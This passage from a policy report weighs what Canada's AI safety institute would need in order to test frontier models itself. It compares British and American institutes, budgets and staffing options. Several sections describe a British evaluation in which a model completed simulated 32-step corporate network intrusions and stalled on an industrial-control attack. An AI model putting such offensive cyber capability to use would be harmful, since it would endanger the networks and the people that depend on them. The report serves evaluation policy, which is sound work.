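A deeper objection is that a government without its own experts may be unable to use the research it pays for. The best-known account of this problem is Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They defined absorptive capacity as a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows.

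In their account, a company's own research produces new products and keeps its staff able to learn from other people's research. A company that closes its laboratory to save money and plans to read its rivals' papers instead may soon have nobody who understands them. Some of the necessary knowledge is about the company's own products and routines, so the company cannot simply buy it from a consultant.

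Where a company would put outside research to commercial use, a government would use it to make better decisions. In the British evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that stood between it and the industrial equipment. The failure therefore revealed little about its ability to attack that equipment, but an inexperienced official could easily have concluded that power stations were safe from it. A newer version of Mythos later completed the same simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

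The British testers warned readers about this in their report, so a careful official could avoid the mistake without being an expert. Not every report includes such a warning, but someone who has run similar tests will ask where the model got stuck even if the report doesn't mention it.

A government might try to solve the problem with one or two specialists who read the research and explain it to everyone else. Cohen and Levinthal called such people gatekeepers and thought they could be useful. But they doubted that a few would be enough when a technology was changing quickly and unpredictably, because it is hard to know in advance which department will need which knowledge. AI is changing in this way, and a weakness in a chatbot might matter to the health department, the police or the people who run elections.

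They also warned that a company that does not invest early in a fast-moving field may fail to notice what it is missing, and so invest too little later. Similarly, Canadian officials who have never run a serious evaluation may underestimate what one requires and see no reason to pay for it.

This argument probably applies less strongly to Canada. Cohen and Levinthal studied American manufacturers, whose rivals had no wish to explain their discoveries, whereas Canada's allies publish their testing software and advise on its use, and Canadian professors will usually answer the government's questions. CAISI's July 2026 guidance on reporting evaluations also suggests that at least some of its staff already understand testing well. The theory supports hiring a small group of people who do the work themselves, but it does not prove that Canada needs an institute as large as Britain's.

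### Testers in Britain and the United States

In 2024, before CAISI's launch, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like* discussed the early institutes abroad as possible templates. The British and American institutes have since become useful comparisons because both do their own testing of AI models.

Britain has put £360 million (about C$655 million) into its AI Security Institute, according to The New York Times. The newspaper does not state how many years this covers, so the figure can't be compared directly with CAISI's C$10 million a year. The 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the British science department, says the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. The institute's website lists 100 or more technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. Publications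 suggest that Canada's institute has about ten researchers.

Salaries probably account for only a small part of the £360 million British budget. An employee in the middle of the pay scale receives about £110,000, and the government adds roughly £18,000 for a pension, so one hundred such employees would cost £12.8 million a year. At that rate the budget would last about 28 years, so most of the money must be for other things, such as computing, grants and support staff, or for many years of work. A country can therefore afford a good testing team without matching the British total.

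The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is closer in size to Canada's CAISI. It was due to receive about US$10 million (C$14 million) in 2026, compared with the Canadian institute's original average of C$10 million a year. By May the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards so its testers can look for national security risks.

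This is the best evidence that an institute with a modest budget can test frontier models, but it makes doing the same in Canada look easier than it would be. Most of the developers are American and have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the US government. The American figure may also leave out help from other agencies, such as staff or secure computers. CAISI's C$4.6 million a year for work outside the CIFAR programme is about a third of what the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation receives.

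### What the Mythos test required

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The British institute, the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, published its findings six days later. The testing may have taken longer than six days, since the institute could have received the model before the announcement. It had also spent three years building its tests.

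The main test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

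| What the test required | Canada | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early access for safety testing | Lacks | The cyber centre gained access to Mythos eight weeks later, to find flaws in Canadian systems |
| A team that can run long tests and explain failures | Lacks | Some NRC researchers have analysed allies' tests, but none has published a full evaluation |
| A simulated company network | Could borrow | Britain has one and has promised to discuss coordinated evaluations |
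| Hacking puzzles of varying difficulty | Could borrow | Allies used similar puzzles in a joint exercise |
| Results from older models for comparison | Could borrow | Britain has tracked hacking ability since 2023 |
| Software for running the tests | Has | Inspect, the British testing tool, is free |
| Money for computing | Has | About C$10,000 for ten attempts, at an assumed price |
| Staff with high security clearances | Has, outside CAISI | The Communications Security Establishment employs them |
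| A way to warn organisations at risk | Has, outside CAISI | The cyber centre already advises them |

The computing estimate comes from the institute's limit of 100 million tokens for each attempt. Ten attempts could use 1 billion tokens, which would cost C$10,000 at C$10 per million. Staff and access would have been much harder to get than the money.

Canada would also need people to interpret the result. Mythos made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but did not claim that it could break into a well-protected bank.

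Test results also depend on the budget for each attempt. Mythos was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so a team that stopped at 10 million would have underestimated its abilities. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that cheap tests may understate the risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An inexperienced team with little money could do real harm by announcing that a dangerous model was unable to complete the test tasks.

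Tests also become less useful as models improve. After the newer Mythos had completed both simulations, the institute was already building harder ones with active defences. If Canada borrowed The Last Ones in 2027, every leading model might be able to finish it. Canada would then learn little about which model was the most dangerous, and would have to borrow another test or build its own.

### The cost of a Canadian testing team

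The estimate below is for teams of 20 and 30 people. The smaller team could have eight people testing hacking ability, four testing safeguards, two biologists, four software engineers and two people to lead the work and explain it to ministers. It could not cover every risk that the British institute studies.

| Yearly cost (C$ million) | 20 people | 30 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay, benefits and ordinary office space | 4.0 | 6.0 |
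| Computing | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Secure space and servers | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Outside experts, travel and software | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 5.6 | 10.0 |

The first row again assumes C$200,000 a person. If Canada wanted to match British pay, C$250,000 would be more realistic, and the totals would rise to C$6.6 million and C$11.5 million.

The computing estimate is based on the smaller team testing four models a year and the larger team testing ten. Each model gets ten attempts at a simulated network, for a total of C$10,000, and five attempts at each of 100 difficult puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, as in the British tests. For each model, the puzzles could use 25 billion tokens, which would cost C$250,000 at C$10 per million. The actual cost should be lower, because a model often solves a puzzle before reaching the limit. But the best models may be expensive to use. At C$30 per million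 tokens, the smaller team's total would rise from C$5.6 million to C$7.7 million.

Secure space is the least certain cost in the estimate. For the smaller team, the estimate includes C$1 million, spread over five years, for a locked room and a few servers, plus C$100,000 a year to run them. For the larger team, it includes C$3 million plus C$200,000 a year. A room for highly classified work could cost much more, unless the team shared one that the Communications Security Establishment already had.

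On these assumptions, the original budget was too small for even the smaller team, which would cost about a fifth more than the C$4.6 million a year that CAISI has for work outside the CIFAR programme. That money also has to pay for the ISED office and the NRC's existing projects. If the C$50 million promised in June 2026 is new and covers five years, the smaller team would leave C$4.4 million a year for other work, while the larger team would use the full C$50 million.

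Judging by its other spending on AI safety, Canada could have afforded both options. The C$150 million for LawZero would pay for the smaller team for nearly 27 years.

### Secondments, contracts and a shared team

Besides making grants or creating a new institute with 20 permanent employees, Canada has the cheaper option of borrowing researchers from Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute. On secondment, they would work for the government for a year or two and then return to their old jobs. The British institute also takes people on secondment.

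Seconding a researcher to the NRC would avoid the problem of pay, because she could keep her existing salary. She would bring current knowledge to the NRC and later return to her institute with a better idea of what officials need. The main difficulty is that few people are available. Vector and Amii have about ten known safety staff between them, so borrowing five would badly weaken their own work. A secondee might also spend part of her year waiting for a security clearance. When she left, the NRC would lose much of what she knew unless permanent staff had worked beside her on the tests.

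Another option is a standing contract, under which ISED or the NRC would pay an institute such as Vector to be ready to test any major model within ten days of its release. Because this would be a purchase rather than a grant, the government could specify the test, own the report and refuse to pay for poor work. It could sign the contract once, before an emergency, and avoid holding a new competition each time it needed a test.

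A contract would improve speed more than any other option at the same price, but it would bring some risks. Vector has corporate sponsors, including Cohere, so another body would have to test Cohere's models. A developer that trusted the Canadian government with an unreleased model might not want a contractor to see it. The government would also have to know what to ask for. If it ordered a test with a limit of 10 million tokens because that was cheaper, Vector could do exactly what the contract required and still give a misleading answer. Cohen and Levinthal's argument also applies here, since a buyer without experts cannot easily tell good work from bad.

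The third option is a team shared with Britain. According to ISED's announcement, the two governments have so far agreed only to explore staff exchanges. They could place five Canadian researchers in the British institute for two years. At C$250,000 a year each, including living costs in London, this would cost C$1.25 million a year. The researchers would return able to run difficult tests themselves.

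Security rules might be an obstacle, because the British institute requires a clearance for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. Britain and Canada already share intelligence and could agree on an exception, but they would have to arrange it in advance. Developers might also object if Canadians could see models that the companies had agreed to share only with Britain.

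How much Britain could pass on is uncertain even without those objections. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025), Thurnherr stressed that the factors behind such decisions fluctuate and that institutes need to keep monitoring them. Canada therefore could not count on receiving the same information every year. American restrictions add to the uncertainty. Washington later lifted its ban on foreign access to Mythos, according to BetaKit, but when the outlet asked whether Canada's cyber centre had regained access, a spokesperson replied only that Canada was still part of the programme.

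These options would work better together than alone, if the government first hired a few permanent experts to run them. Suppose the NRC had ten permanent testers, costing C$2 million a year in total, and five secondees, costing C$1 million. With the same budget for computing, secure space and outside experts as the team of 20, the total would be C$4.6 million a year. That equals the whole amount the ISED office and the NRC now share, so the government would need new money. This plan would take a little under half of the June pledge, if that pledge covers five years.

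The institute should hire the ten permanent staff first. They could start by testing models that are already public. After a year they would know which tests to borrow from Britain, which to buy from Vector and which to build themselves. They would also have published results to show OpenAI or Anthropic when asking for a model before its release.
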